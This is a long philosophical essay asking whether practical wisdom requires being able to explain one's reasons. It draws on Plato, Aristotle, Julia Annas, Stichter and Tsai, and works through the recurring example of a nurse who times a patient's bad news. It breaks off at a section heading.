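# Does practical wisdom require the ability to explain one's reasons?

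## What would it mean for practical wisdom to require giving reasons?

Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Aristotle's Greek) is the settled capacity to judge well what to do in particular situations, for the sake of living well. People need it for decisions that no single goal settles, such as whether to report a friend who has cheated, or whether to leave one's children with their grandparents and go abroad for work. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether someone who makes such decisions well must also be able to explain them. Some think that a person who cannot explain her choices has good instincts at best. Others think that the best judges often see what to do but can say little about how they saw it.

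Practical wisdom is distinct from theoretical wisdom and from the ability to give good advice. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, imagines a scientist who has mastered chemistry, physics and psychology but is casually cruel and has no idea how to cope with a quarrel. She has theoretical wisdom, a deep grasp of how things are, but no practical wisdom. Swartwood also imagines a person who gives others inspiring advice but blunders through his own life, and compares him to a chess "expert" who never wins a game. Talking fluently about how to live is therefore not enough for practical wisdom, and the dispute is over whether it is necessary.

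A virtue is an excellent trait of character, such as honesty, courage or compassion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), it is a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways, and it includes accepting certain considerations as reasons. A trader who deals fairly only because he fears getting caught is therefore not honest. People with good intentions also need practical wisdom to act well. The entry contrasts the virtuous adult with "nice adolescents", who mean well but get things wrong because they do not know what will help or which feature of a situation matters most. On this definition a virtuous person acts for reasons, which is different from being able to state them.

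A skill is an ability to do something well that a person acquires through practice. Aristotle's examples are building houses and playing the lyre. Philosophers compare virtue with skill because both involve knowing how to act well in particular situations, and because skill is easier to study. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, adds that researchers can follow people from novice to expert, and that moral knowledge looks less mysterious if it resembles what a builder knows. Some philosophers say only that virtues draw on skills, others that people learn and exercise virtues much as they do skills, and others that virtues are a special type of skill. The phrase "skill model of virtue" covers the last two views.

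Unlike a chess master, a wise person has to judge which ends matter and how they fit into a good life. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, so a chess master never has to ask whether winning is worth it. Even if she doesn't need to be able to explain her moves, a wise person might still need to be able to explain her ends.

### The nurse who waits

Suppose an experienced nurse on a cancer ward has to give a patient a bad scan result. She goes to his bed, asks whether he has eaten, and leaves without telling him. When his daughter arrives an hour and a half later, the nurse sits down with them both and tells them. A junior colleague later asks her why she waited. She says, "It wasn't the moment," and when he presses her, she repeats it.

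I will assume that she was right. She might not have been, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a failure of practical wisdom hiding a hurtful truth from someone who really needs it, in the belief that this benefits him. Waiting ninety minutes is harmless if nothing depends on the delay, but it would be a serious mistake if the man were about to sign a consent form for surgery.

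Her answer does report something. Cullity's *Stupid Goodness* discusses people who leave a building because it "felt unsafe". They can name the feeling, which gives them a reason to leave if it is reliable, but they cannot name the features of the building that caused it. The nurse is in much the same position, and some philosophers would ask no more of her. Stichter's *Ethical Expertise* (2007) quotes John McDowell, who holds that a kind person need only think of her act as "the thing to do".

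To reach the lowest level of articulacy, the nurse would have to point to what mattered, which was that the patient was alone and his daughter was on her way. This takes hardly any vocabulary. If the colleague had been at the bedside, "look at him" might have been enough.

The colleague could ask a harder question if, on the same afternoon, the nurse had given equally bad news to a woman two beds along without waiting for her husband, who was due within the hour. Why did she wait in the man's case but not in the woman's? The nurse might answer that the man stops listening when he is frightened and relies on his daughter to ask the questions, and that he had nothing to decide before evening. The woman had asked outright and wanted time to compose herself before her husband came. From this answer, the colleague learns when a relative's expected arrival is a reason to wait. If the nurse had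 said only that the daughter was coming, he could not have ruled out that she waits for relatives out of habit.

She could go further and state a general principle: give bad news when the person can take it in and has the support he wants, unless waiting would deprive him of something he needs. Swartwood notes that particular decisions can have reasons and principles behind them even if good judgment is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules could capture it in a form that people could apply without further judgment. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Julia Annas, he says we shouldn't expect a computer manual for life, where we can look up our situation and find the answer. A newcomer to the ward could learn the nurse's principle without knowing how to tell which patients can take bad news in.

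The most demanding level is defending the choice to a critic. The man's son telephones the next day, angry. He says that the news was his father's, that the nurse had no business deciding a grown man couldn't hear it without his daughter in the room, and that his father might have wanted to tell her himself. The nurse can't answer him by repeating the principle. She has to explain why the harm of hearing the news alone outweighed the man's say over his own medical information, or admit that she should have asked him at four o'clock whether he wanted company for the result.

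Being able to explain a choice at one of these levels does not guarantee being able to explain it at another. A student who has memorised a protocol for breaking bad news can recite the principle but be unable to say why it favoured waiting with the man and not with the woman. Stichter complains that it is unclear what counts as a sufficient explanation, and asks whether a chess player would have to rule out every other possible move. The same problem affects the articulacy requirement, the claim that a person counts as an expert, or as wise, only if she can explain her choices. Two people who agree about the nurse can still argue about the requirement if no one has said which level it sets.

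"Can" also needs care. Cullity separates the competence to do something from the opportunity to exercise it. A nurse who runs off to answer an alarm, or who keeps quiet because the son has no right to his father's records, lacks only the opportunity, and no sensible requirement would count that against her. It also matters who has to do the explaining. A researcher who shadowed the nurse for a year might be able to write down the reasons she responds to, even if she can't articulate them herself. Stichter points out that this would satisfy a weaker requirement than the one Annas has in mind, which the expert herself must meet.

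### Four things "require" might mean

Suppose the colleague concludes that a wise nurse ought to be able to explain at least the difference between the man and the woman. He may mean that being able to explain is part of wisdom, which is a constitutive requirement. On that view, a nurse who cannot explain the difference lacks some wisdom, however well her patients fare. Swartwood adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's terms for two opposing views. Intellectualism is the view that a fully wise and virtuous person can always explain why her action is right, and Naivety is the view that she need not be able to.

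Cullity observes that aphasia can leave people able to understand and follow reasons but unable to describe them. Suppose a stroke does this to the nurse, but her sense of timing at the bedside stays as good as ever. A defender of the constitutive requirement must say either that she has become less wise or that her grasp of reasons can be explicit even though she can't put it into words.

A developmental requirement concerns how the nurse became wise. Swartwood argues that quick judgments are likely to be reliable only if experience and reflection have shaped and tested them. Many people, for example, once had the intuition that interracial relationships were wrong, and it did not survive scrutiny. In *Virtue and Heroism*, Annas (2016) describes learners who start by imitating others and following simple instructions, and who later come to understand the reasons for what they do. So perhaps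 the nurse spent her first years on the ward under a senior colleague who made her explain every such decision. She may since have lost the ability to explain them, as people forget the grammar lessons they used to learn a second language. Someone who accepts this account can say that she had to explain her decisions to become wise but does not have to now. Swartwood cautiously infers that if reflection formed the judgment, perhaps the wise will usually be able to explain it.

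The ward manager has a different interest in the nurse's explanation. She has never watched the nurse work and must decide whether to let her break bad news unsupervised, so she needs the explanation as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is reckless to credit someone with a virtue on the strength of one action, or even several similar ones, especially without knowing her reasons. But an explanation can be evidence of wisdom without being part of it, just as a good reference is not part of being a good employee. The lack of an explanation can also mislead. Stichter describes Patricia Benner's study of nurses with a record of life-saving decisions in emergencies, who often could not fully say how they had known what to do. Others in the hospital assumed that people who could not explain did not know, so they took the nurses' judgments less seriously than doctors',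 even though the nurses' record was better evidence than their explanations.

One can even accept the constitutive requirement and reject the evidential one. If every wise nurse can explain their reasons well but many foolish people can too, a good explanation gives the manager little evidence that a nurse is wise.

The patient may want an explanation without doubting her judgment. When he asks why she said nothing at four o'clock, he may think she owes him an answer even if he is glad she waited. The requirement to explain is then a social one. In Cullity's example, a man blocks your driveway in an emergency, apologises and offers to compensate you, but never thinks to tell you why he did it. He has failed to treat you with respect. For Cullity, however, a person who tries her best to spell out her reasons and fails has not been disrespectful, and a story or an analogy may serve as an explanation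 without naming the reason.

The nurse may have judged the timing perfectly and still owe the patient more than four words. Hills resists separating the judgment from the explanation. In Swartwood's summary, she argues that being just or compassionate often includes justifying oneself to others or advising them, so someone who cannot do this falls short in virtue itself. The argument is strong when the situation called for an explanation. If the man lay awake that night wondering what else the staff were keeping from him, a wise nurse would have seen that he needed to hear why she waited. The argument is weaker for the four o'clock decision taken alone, which was equally good whether or not she could describe it later.

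### Deliberating, explaining and being right about oneself

The nurse probably did not deliberate before she acted; she looked at the patient and knew what to do. Experts can perform well with little conscious attention, which psychologists call automaticity. But acting quickly does not show that she would be unable to explain her action afterwards. According to a review of Annas's *Intelligent Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Annas accepts that practice can eliminate conscious deliberation but holds that the practitioner could still explain her decision in retrospect. Evidence that wise people act without stopping to think therefore does not count against her view. Conversely, the nurse might have spent ten minutes weighing what to do and remember none of it a month later.

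Her explanation might also be false. Suppose she says that she waited because the man was alone, when in fact she was at the end of a double shift and dreaded the conversation. If she believes what she says, she is confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of her own reasons. A faithful explanation would match what produced her judgment. An after-the-fact reconstruction, which a person composes after judging, may be faithful or confabulated. Cullity draws on psychological research to warn that people are not especially trustworthy judges of their own motives.

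An explanation can be false about why someone acted and still cite a good reason for the act. The man was alone, which counted in favour of waiting even if the nurse didn't think of it at the time. That reason may satisfy the son if he wants to know only whether it was right to wait. But the manager, who has to predict what the nurse will do with the next patient, would be better off with "it wasn't the moment" than with a convincing explanation that gives the wrong cause.

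### The two main positions

Annas holds that a virtuous person is like an expert who can "explain and justify her particular decisions and judgements" from a general grasp of principles (quoted in Stichter). On Annas's view, the nurse may act without pausing to think, but she falls short of full virtue if she can never say more than "it wasn't the moment".

Like Stichter, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who wrote together on how people acquire skills, hold that experts respond from long experience and often can't fully explain their responses. On their view, the nurse's short answer doesn't count against her judgment, even if she owes the patient a longer one.

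## Did Plato and Aristotle think a wise person must be able to give an account?

Annas draws her idea of skill mainly from Plato's early dialogues, in which Socrates questions people with a reputation for knowing something. In Plato's *Laches* (translated 1924), two fathers cannot decide whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. They consult two Athenian generals, Laches and Nicias, who disagree, so one of the fathers asks Socrates to cast the deciding vote. Socrates answers that they should decide by knowledge rather than by majority, so if one of them is an expert, the others should follow him even if no one else agrees with him.

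Socrates first suggests looking for someone who has had good teachers. Laches objects that some people have become more skilled without teachers than others have with them. Socrates grants this, but he would not believe such a person's claim to be skilled without seeing more than one example of their good work. By this test an expert does not have to explain anything, so a self-taught general who keeps winning would pass.

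Socrates then argues that anyone who advises on how to make young men better must know what virtue is, and that a person who knows what something is should be able to put it into words. Laches agrees. They start with courage, and Laches says that a courageous man stays at his post and does not run away. Socrates reminds him that the Spartans at Plataea fell back from the Persian shields, then turned round and won the battle. He wants a definition that also covers courage at sea, in illness, in poverty and against one's own desires. Laches suggests endurance of the soul, and under questioning narrows this to wise endurance. But Socrates then describes a soldier who holds out because he has calculated that help is coming and that he has the better ground. Laches thinks that an opposing soldier who stands against him is braver, although his endurance is more foolish.

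By now Laches is annoyed because he feels that he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words. Socrates remarks that people would judge the two of them brave by their deeds but not by their words. Laches has already told the company how well Socrates behaved in the retreat from Delium in 424 BC, so a man can fail to define courage without being a coward.

If people can always say what they know, the failure shows that neither man knows what courage is. But a brave man needs that knowledge only if courage is a kind of knowledge. Nicias thinks it is, and defines it as knowledge of what to fear and what to dare. He has often heard Socrates say that a man is good at whatever he is wise in. He cannot defend his definition either, and the dialogue ends without a definition of courage. A reader could conclude that even these veterans fall short of true courage, but could equally conclude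 that courage is not knowledge, or that people know things they cannot say.

Socrates also asks a great deal of Laches, who must give a general definition of courage and then defend it against a critic. Laches could probably have managed the easier task of explaining why he held a position on a particular morning, perhaps by pointing to a gap in the line.

### Why medicine is a skill and cookery a knack

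In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated 1925), Socrates calls rhetoric a knack rather than a skill (*techne* in Greek, which older translations call "art"). A knack is an ability that people pick up by imitation or trial without grasping why it works. He compares rhetoric with cookery. Doctors, he says, have studied the nature of their patients and the causes of what they themselves do, and can give an account of both, while cooks rely on routine and on remembering what usually happens.

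Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, admits that this seems highly implausible on the face of it and that cooks might well be indignant. Part of the trouble is that Socrates complains both that cooks cannot explain what they do and that they aim at pleasure instead of health. He says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of boys over who knew more about food, the doctor would starve. This is a good reason not to let cooks decide what people eat, but it concerns their goal, since a cook who could explain exactly why children like sweets would still be a bad judge of a child's diet.

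Suppose a healer aims at health and reliably restores it, but cannot say why her remedies work. The complaint about pleasure does not apply to her, but Socrates would still refuse to call her skilled, because he refuses to call any irrational practice a skill. He offers to defend this claim if his opponent Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, disputes it, but Polus does not.

Other Greeks would have disputed it. Stichter relies on D. S. Hutchinson's reconstruction of a fourth-century quarrel between "intellectualists" such as Plato, who held that a skilled person understands the principles of her field, and "empiricists", who held that skill comes from experience. They argued partly over medicine. Some Hippocratic doctors thought that prescribing for a patient required comprehensive knowledge of the universe. *On Ancient Medicine* replied that medicine had advanced by trial and error, without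 deep theories, and that doctors would eventually perfect it in the same way. The treatise traced medicine's origin to the discovery that sick people cannot eat what healthy people eat, an account that makes medicine more like cookery than Socrates allows.

Polus had already taken the empiricist side about skills in general when he told Socrates's friend Chaerephon that people discovered them through experience. Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, held that a learner needs natural talent, practice and some instruction. Plato's Socrates dismissed that instruction as rules of thumb. Hutchinson thinks Plato praised theoretical medicine mainly to compete with teachers like these. If so, medicine was not a neutral example, and Plato was assuming something about doctors that some doctors denied.

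According to Hutchinson, Plato later regarded medicine as an imprecise skill derived from experience. But he still admired doctors who explain themselves. In the *Laws*, one of his last works, he contrasts slave doctors, who go by experience, with free doctors, who understand the theory and explain the treatment to their patients.

### Aristotle on knowing why

Aristotle distinguishes experience from skill in the *Metaphysics*. A man has experience if he remembers that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it helped Socrates and several others. He has skill if he judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as phlegmatic people with a burning fever. Experienced people know that something is so, while skilled people also know why, which enables them to teach. Aristotle compares manual workers, who act from habit, to fire, which burns without knowing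 what it does.

Socrates could have agreed with all this. But Aristotle also quotes with approval Polus's saying that experience made art, and he concedes that experience is in no way inferior to skill in action. People with experience succeed even more often than people who have theory without experience, because a doctor has to cure a particular person, such as Callias, and not mankind in general. On his account, skilled people are wiser because they know the causes, not because they get better results. He does not say whether an experienced healer would do as well as a doctor who had both experience and theory, which is what a patient would want to know.

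The *Metaphysics* passage, however, is about skill, which Aristotle treats separately from practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. There he calls practical wisdom a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods", and says that people who have it deliberate well about the good life in general. A just person must do just acts by choice and for their own sake, and choice involves reasoning about how to reach an end. Children and animals can have a natural tendency to be brave or fair, but Aristotle compares them, without reason, to a strong body that stumbles all the harder because it cannot see. He therefore thinks Socrates was half right, because the virtues involve a rational principle but are not forms of knowledge.

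Aristotle also holds that a person who reaches the right conclusion about what to do from a false premise has not deliberated well. Suppose the nurse delayed the bad scan result because she wrongly believed that hospital rules required a relative to be present. Delaying would still have been the right thing to do, but Aristotle would find fault with her reasoning even if she explained it perfectly.

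It is less clear that a virtuous person must deliberate every time. Finnigan (2015), in *Phronēsis in Aristotle*, sets out three claims that seem inconsistent: virtuous acts always involve practical wisdom, practical wisdom always involves deliberate choice, and people can act virtuously without deliberating. Aristotle says things that support each one. He says that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, yet he also says that courage shows best in emergencies, when there is no time to work out what to do. One could resolve the conflict by counting undeliberated acts as less than fully virtuous, but this is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's view that a soldier who stands firm in an ambush gives a better sign of courage than one who had time to deliberate.

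### What experienced people see

Aristotle's remarks about particular cases seem to favour the empiricists. In a passage that Stichter quotes, he says that statements about action can only be sketchy, because action has no more uniformity than health does. Particular cases do not fall under any rule, he says, so people have to consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. This is a reason not to expect a wise person to derive each decision from precise principles, but we could still expect her to say what she noticed, just as a navigator with no general theory of weather can point to the cloud that made him turn back.

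Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He thinks that young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because knowledge of particulars takes years of experience. He also knew that people can say the right words before they understand them, since he says that young people who take up philosophy or natural science "merely use the proper language", without conviction.

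He also separates practical wisdom, the ability to command what should be done, from what he calls understanding, which is only the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about a practical matter. A critic who assesses the nurse's explanation uses understanding, and perhaps the nurse does too when she looks back over her own decision. Aristotle says that we generally credit the same people with both abilities, but he does not say that practical wisdom requires understanding.

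Soon afterwards, in the line that defenders of inarticulate experts like best, Aristotle tells his readers to attend to the "undemonstrated sayings and opinions" of experienced, older or practically wise people no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye to see correctly. So a lack of proof is no reason to ignore them. But by "demonstration" Aristotle means a deduction from first principles that could not be otherwise, which he has already said is impossible in matters of action. An old woman who tells her grandson not to lend money to a friend, because the friend has lied to him twice, gives him a reason without demonstrating anything in this sense. Aristotle is also talking about people's sayings, and he doesn't discuss someone who sees what to do but can say nothing about it.

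Aristotle's advice to trust what experienced old people say without proof is hard to follow without knowing which of them judge well. Socrates's test in the *Laches*, whether someone has done good work in more than one case, would help, and it would not require the old people to explain themselves.

### Did Aristotle think virtue was a skill?

Modern philosophers also disagree about whether Aristotle accepted the skill model of virtue. Annas, whom Stichter quotes, says that Aristotle rejected it and was "a lone voice" in doing so, since Plato and the Stoics, a later Greek school, held that virtue is the skill of living. Aristotle does say that practical wisdom is "a virtue and not an art". He reasons that making something has an end beyond itself, whereas good action is its own end. He adds that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, but that the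 reverse is true of practical wisdom. Neither reason concerns explaining, so someone could accept both and still disagree with Annas about whether a wise person must give an account.

Stichter replies that Aristotle rejected only Plato's model of skill. Hutchinson claims that Aristotle regularly "turns Plato upside down" on skill and sides with Isocrates, and Stichter finds the same pattern in the *Ethics*. Aristotle says there that people become builders by building and become just by doing just acts, and that ethics is as imprecise as navigation. On this reading, virtue is much like a skill as the empiricists understood skill.

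Stichter is persuasive about the role of practice but less so about medicine. He quotes the passage about phlegmatic patients to show that Aristotle's skilled doctor needs only general truths learned from experience. But his quotation stops just before Aristotle says that skilled people know the cause and merely experienced people do not, which is very close to Socrates's distinction between doctors and cooks. Stichter could rightly answer that knowing why a remedy works on fevers is far from having a unified theory of medicine. Aristotle's doctor seems to know more than an empiricist would require, but less than Plato would.

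In *Aristotle and Expertise*, Birondo argues that Aristotle underrated skill. A surgeon who makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations is not an expert in the full sense, even if she could do better whenever she wanted to. Learning that a prosecutor caused a mistrial on purpose doesn't restore anyone's confidence in her either. If Birondo is right, deliberate failure counts against experts as well as against the virtuous, which weakens one of Aristotle's reasons for separating skill from practical wisdom. Experts also have to interpret their goals. For example, a doctor must decide what pursuing health means when a competent patient with an incurable condition asks to come off life support. Birondo suggests that Aristotle overlooked this because he lived in a slave economy and shared, or at least relied on, his well-bred students' habit of judging crafts by their products.

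Birondo holds that an expert must reflect on what her work is for, which a person with a mere knack never does. His argument does not depend on whether she must also be able to tell others what she concluded.

Aristotle's Greek also leaves it unclear whether a wise person must be able to give an account. The word *logos* can mean an account that someone gives, but it can also mean reason or a rational principle. Plato uses it in the *Gorgias* for the account that cooks lack, and W. D. Ross translates it as "theory" in the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle says that skilled people have it. When Aristotle calls practical wisdom a "reasoned" state, the literal phrase is "with *logos*". He may mean that wise people can give an account, which would put him close to Plato, or that reason guides them, in which case the nurse could qualify without being able to say more than "it wasn't the moment".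 His example of practical wisdom is the statesman Pericles, who he says could see what was good for himself and for people in general. But Pericles was also a famous orator, so the example does not show whether Aristotle would have thought him any less wise if he had been unable to explain what he saw.

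## Why does Julia Annas hold that virtuous people can explain their choices?

Annas applies Plato's demand for an account to ordinary people who are trying to become honest or brave. In the 1990s she argued from the nature of skill that experts, and therefore virtuous people, can explain themselves. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) she argued instead from how people learn.

The earlier argument was partly a reply to other virtue ethicists who, like Alasdair MacIntyre, stress the traditions in which people learn the virtues and care less about whether people can justify what they do. In *Virtue as a Skill* (1995), Annas answers that the ancients compared virtue with skill because a skilled person can reflect on her actions and justify them, not because both are matters of habit. In a 1993 passage that Stichter quotes, she had already rejected the view that virtue is a "non-generalizable sensitivity",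 a feel for particular cases from which nothing general follows.

### Three marks of a real skill

According to the 1995 article, a real skill is teachable, and an expert in it has a unified grasp of the whole field and can give an account of what she does. The requirement of a unified grasp is stricter than it sounds. In one of Plato's dialogues, a performer called Ion can talk brilliantly about Homer but has little to say about other poets. Annas follows Socrates in concluding that Ion has no skill in poetry at all, though most people would say he knows part of his subject. Socrates reasons that anyone who understood the principles of poetry could apply them to every poet. Stichter reports an objection from the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who asks whether a heart surgeon is no expert because she cannot do other kinds of surgery.

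Annas connects the three marks in *The Structure of Virtue* (2003). She says that a completely inarticulate teacher can hardly teach, and that what an expert teaches must form a coherent whole rather than a collection of tips. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that experts must be able to justify their decisions from general principles, as Annas expects. Most teaching needs far less than that. The nurse who tells her colleague to look at the patient is not completely inarticulate, and he may learn something from her.

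She also admits that this demand is "likely to be quite false of a number of examples of actual skills". A plumber might insist that he learned his trade by watching another plumber and never worked out any principles. Annas answers that Socrates cared about the structure of certain skills, not about everything people call a skill. That is a fair reading of Socrates, but if only some skills have this structure, she needs a separate reason to think that virtue is more like medicine as Plato describes it than like this plumber's trade.

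One argument in *The Structure of Virtue* starts from the claim that no one can stop caring about how her own life goes in the way a mechanic can stop caring about cars. By the time a person starts to think about her life, she already has a family, a job and a set of values that other people gave her. Annas calls these her raw materials. A virtuous person works on them so that her life comes from her own understanding rather than from conformity. She could hardly do this without reflecting on what she has inherited, though it is less obvious that she must be able to tell anyone else what she concluded.

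### What a learner has to grasp

*Intelligent Virtue* replaces the three marks with two features, the "need to learn" and the "drive to aspire". Annas (2016) explains both in *Virtue, Skill and Vice*. The need to learn means that a learner needs other people who already know how to do what she is learning. Sensible people learn building from others, and children start learning virtue from parents, friends and books long before they can judge what they are learning. A learner with the drive to aspire tries to understand the point of what she does, to make the ability her own and to keep improving. Annas thinks that vices lack this drive. People do learn to be cowards, but they don't review their past actions to check that they were cowardly enough.

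Annas derives the need for explanation from these features. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People become virtuous by learning from others who already have some virtue.
2. A learner who only copies her teachers will go wrong in new situations.
3. So she has to grasp why they act as they do.
4. Teachers pass on this grasp by giving reasons.
5. So someone who has learned to be virtuous can give reasons for what she does.

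Annas sums this up by writing that people acquire virtue through "the giving and receiving of reasons", whereas they pick up a knack without any (quoted in DRMacIver's 2021 blog post *Revisiting Intelligent Virtue*).

Most people would agree that virtue has to be learned and that copying has limits. Annas imagines a young person who knows bravery only from stories about warriors and then sees a friend bravely facing cancer in hospital, where there is no charge or last stand to copy. The nurse's junior colleague would have the same problem if he copied her delay, because he would make the woman two beds along wait for a husband she didn't want to wait for.

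Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, doubts that the young person needs to work out what the warrior and the patient have in common. A soldier accepts a danger he could run away from, while a cancer patient cannot escape the danger, and soldiers who cope well with one kind of danger often cope badly with another. Adams also cites a very large study of moral education in grades 5 to 8, which found that children's honesty in one type of situation correlated little with their honesty in others. He suggests that children need to know what is wrong with lying, with stealing and with cheating on a test, and that the answers differ. If he is right, this is a problem for the unified grasp that Annas wanted in 1995, but less of a problem for articulacy, since a child who could give all three answers would be explaining herself well.

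The claim that a learner must grasp the reasons behind her teachers' actions supports the view that some grasp of reasons is part of practical wisdom itself, not only a step in acquiring it. A nurse with thirty years' experience still meets patients unlike any she has had before, so whatever took her beyond copying her teachers must still be part of her ability. But she might grasp the reasons without being able to state them. Years of practice and correction could have taught her to respond to the right things in unfamiliar patients, as the Dreyfus brothers believe they do.

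The only part of the argument that involves speech is the claim that teachers pass on their understanding by giving reasons. Adams's childhood fits this claim. His parents argued with their children about right and wrong, and the children joined in more vigorously as they got older. They talked about selfishness and what people owe each other, but hardly ever about virtues. But teaching can also rely on simpler remarks. De Caro, Vaccarezza and Niccoli (2021), in *Emotional skillfulness and virtue acquisition*, compare two ways of teaching a child to be kind. An adult can make him share his snacks every day until it becomes routine. Or she can point out that a classmate is always alone, ask him to imagine what that is like, and let him see how pleased the other child is when somebody shares. The second adult uses words mainly to direct his attention, which is the lowest level of articulacy,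 and she might have no idea how to defend kindness to a critic.

Annas's claim is also about teachers. A village could preserve its virtues for centuries even if only some of its good people could explain their choices, as long as the rest learned from them.

Someone who was given reasons while learning may not be able to give them later, because a learner may forget the reasons and keep the judgment. Annas can reply that how a person learned a virtue remains essential to it, since she holds that a virtue's nature "can't be understood independently of that history". Yet a history can be essential to something without every part of it lasting. Naturalised citizens must have gone through naturalisation, which in many countries includes a test on the constitution, but they are still citizens if they forget the answers.

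The drive to aspire gives Annas a better reply, because it never ends. She thinks that virtues, like skills, are always growing or weakening, so even a very good person is still learning, including about whether the things her culture taught her are really good or only conventional. Suppose a woman grew up in a family that cheats on its taxes and calls this prudence. To see what is wrong with it, she has to compare what her relatives call prudence with what they would call theft if someone did it to them. She could hardly get far with that comparison without putting some of it into words, if only to herself. If she just felt ashamed, signed an honest return and never thought about it again, she would have no idea what else her family had got wrong.

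This supports a fairly modest requirement that lasts into mature virtue. The woman has to be able to say why one case differs from another, but she doesn't need a theory of honesty. In the 2011 book, Annas generally asks for reasons of this sort, whereas in the 1995 article she asked for principles that unify a field. *Between too intellectualist and not intellectualist enough* (2021) discusses the charge that Annas undervalues experience and habituation, and concludes that *Intelligent Virtue* strikes the right balance.

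### Acting without stopping to think

Annas says that a generous person just gives, whereas someone who must first overcome his reluctance has self-control but not yet virtue. In *The phenomenology of virtue* (2008), she compares virtuous activity with "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a demanding activity that is going well. A pianist in the middle of a sonata listens and adjusts all the time without thinking about which finger comes next. Annas argues that this absorption leaves room for thoughtful involvement, so the pianist may well be able to say afterwards why she slowed down before the last page.

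Hasselberger, in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, treats the lack of deliberation in skilled action as a puzzle for anyone who models virtue on skill, and criticises both Annas's account and Hubert Dreyfus's. The puzzle is particularly difficult for Annas because she wants to distinguish virtue from mere routine, which is also quick and comes from practice. If she says that the difference lies in the reasons a virtuous person could give later, it is unclear what those reasons were doing at the time. If they had no effect on the act, the later explanation looks like a separate accomplishment, like a pianist's ability to write good programme notes.

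Her best answer is that a routine response is the same every time, while a virtuous one fits the situation. Someone driving out of habit heads for the office even when she has a dentist's appointment. A generous person takes soup to one sick neighbour but not to another, because she has noticed that he hates visitors. Adams accepts this part of the account and thinks it explains how a habit can be intelligent. But this is a difference in what people do, and a woman who had never explained anything could still treat her two neighbours differently. So the comparison with flow gives no further reason to think that a virtuous person must be able to explain herself.

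### Gardeners and athletes

In 1993 Annas conceded that gardeners can be experts without being able to state the principles they rely on, but replied that gardening is unlike virtue in this respect. *Intelligent Virtue* adds that outstanding athletes are often worse than their coaches at passing on what they know, and that in many such cases what matters is natural talent or mastery of technique. She says these examples don't affect her account, because she compares virtue only with skills that involve the need to learn and the drive to aspire.

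The reply works for some athletes. If a sprinter wins because of the muscles she was born with, we shouldn't expect her to be able to teach anyone else to do it. The reply works less well for gardeners. A gardener might have learned from her father, lost many plants over forty years and still try something new every spring. She moves a failing rose to the north wall, where it recovers, but she can only say that it looked unhappy. She has learned from others, copes with new cases and keeps trying to get better. If there are gardeners like her, a person can have the need to learn and the drive to aspire without being able to explain her choices. Annas could reply that the gardener's drive to aspire is incomplete because she does not understand roses. But that would make the ability to explain part of what the drive to aspire means, so Annas could not use that drive to show that virtuous people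 need the ability.

Annas would do better to say why honesty is harder than rose growing to learn without words. The gardener finds out within a few weeks whether she was right, but the woman from the tax-dodging family might never find out, since cheating can pay for decades and everyone she loves approves of it. When results don't correct their mistakes, people may have to rely on criticism, which usually takes the form of reasons.

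### Does being able to explain make people more successful?

Cheng-Hung Tsai, a philosopher at Academia Sinica in Taipei, agrees with Annas that experts must be articulate. But he argued in 2016 that neither her argument nor her answer to the counterexamples is convincing, and he offered an argument from success instead. Someone who succeeds in only one kind of situation has a very limited ability. With practice she may succeed in several, and if she can also explain her skill, Tsai argues, she will succeed in still more. Explaining a skill includes saying why a certain way of doing things would fail, so an articulate expert can assess a risk before she takes it. Tsai thinks this ability to assess risks gives extra support to the claim that ethical experts must be articulate, because morality is so serious.

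Suppose the nurse moves to a hospital where relatives often ask the staff to hide a bad diagnosis from the patient. Her sense of timing comes from wards where relatives helped patients take in the truth. If she can say that she waited for the daughter because the man relied on his daughter to ask questions, she can see that this is no reason to wait for a son who plans to stop his mother from hearing anything. A nurse who knew only that it "wasn't the moment" might keep waiting for relatives until a patient suffered as a result.

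Being able to explain is useful, but Tsai's argument requires it to be necessary. A good memory and another twenty years on the wards would also help the nurse succeed in more situations, but no one would say that she must have both to count as an expert. With enough varied experience, an inarticulate nurse could succeed in more situations than a younger one who explains herself very well. The seriousness of morality is a reason to want wider success, however people achieve it. Articulacy would be necessary only if a wise person had to handle situations that no one could handle without it. Advising a friend and answering the patient's angry son are such situations, but only because the task there is to explain.

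Tsai has since developed a related argument, in *Beyond intuitive know-how* (2022), that does not depend on greater success. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which an archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. The shot was skilful, but the archer deserves no credit for hitting the target. Sosa also describes a huntress, Diana, who has drunk a lot of wine and shoots at a distant rabbit in fog. She thinks she will probably miss, but she is better than she realises and hits it through skill. Sosa thinks her success still involved some luck, because it did not depend on sound judgment about whether to take the shot. Tsai concludes that the best kind of know-how combines the ability to do something with the ability to assess one's chances of doing it well.

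A wise nurse seems to need something like this. She should know, for example, that her sense of timing is unreliable at the end of a double shift. But knowing when to trust a judgment is different from being able to explain it. Diana might know exactly which shots are beyond her and have no idea how she knows. Tsai describes the more reflective kind of know-how as "better or more creditable", so someone without it could still be an expert, though a less admirable one. In *Wisdom*, Tsai goes further and argues that wisdom combines a practical skill with an articulate one, but the example of Diana isn't enough to support that claim.

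### Deliberation in learning and in hard cases

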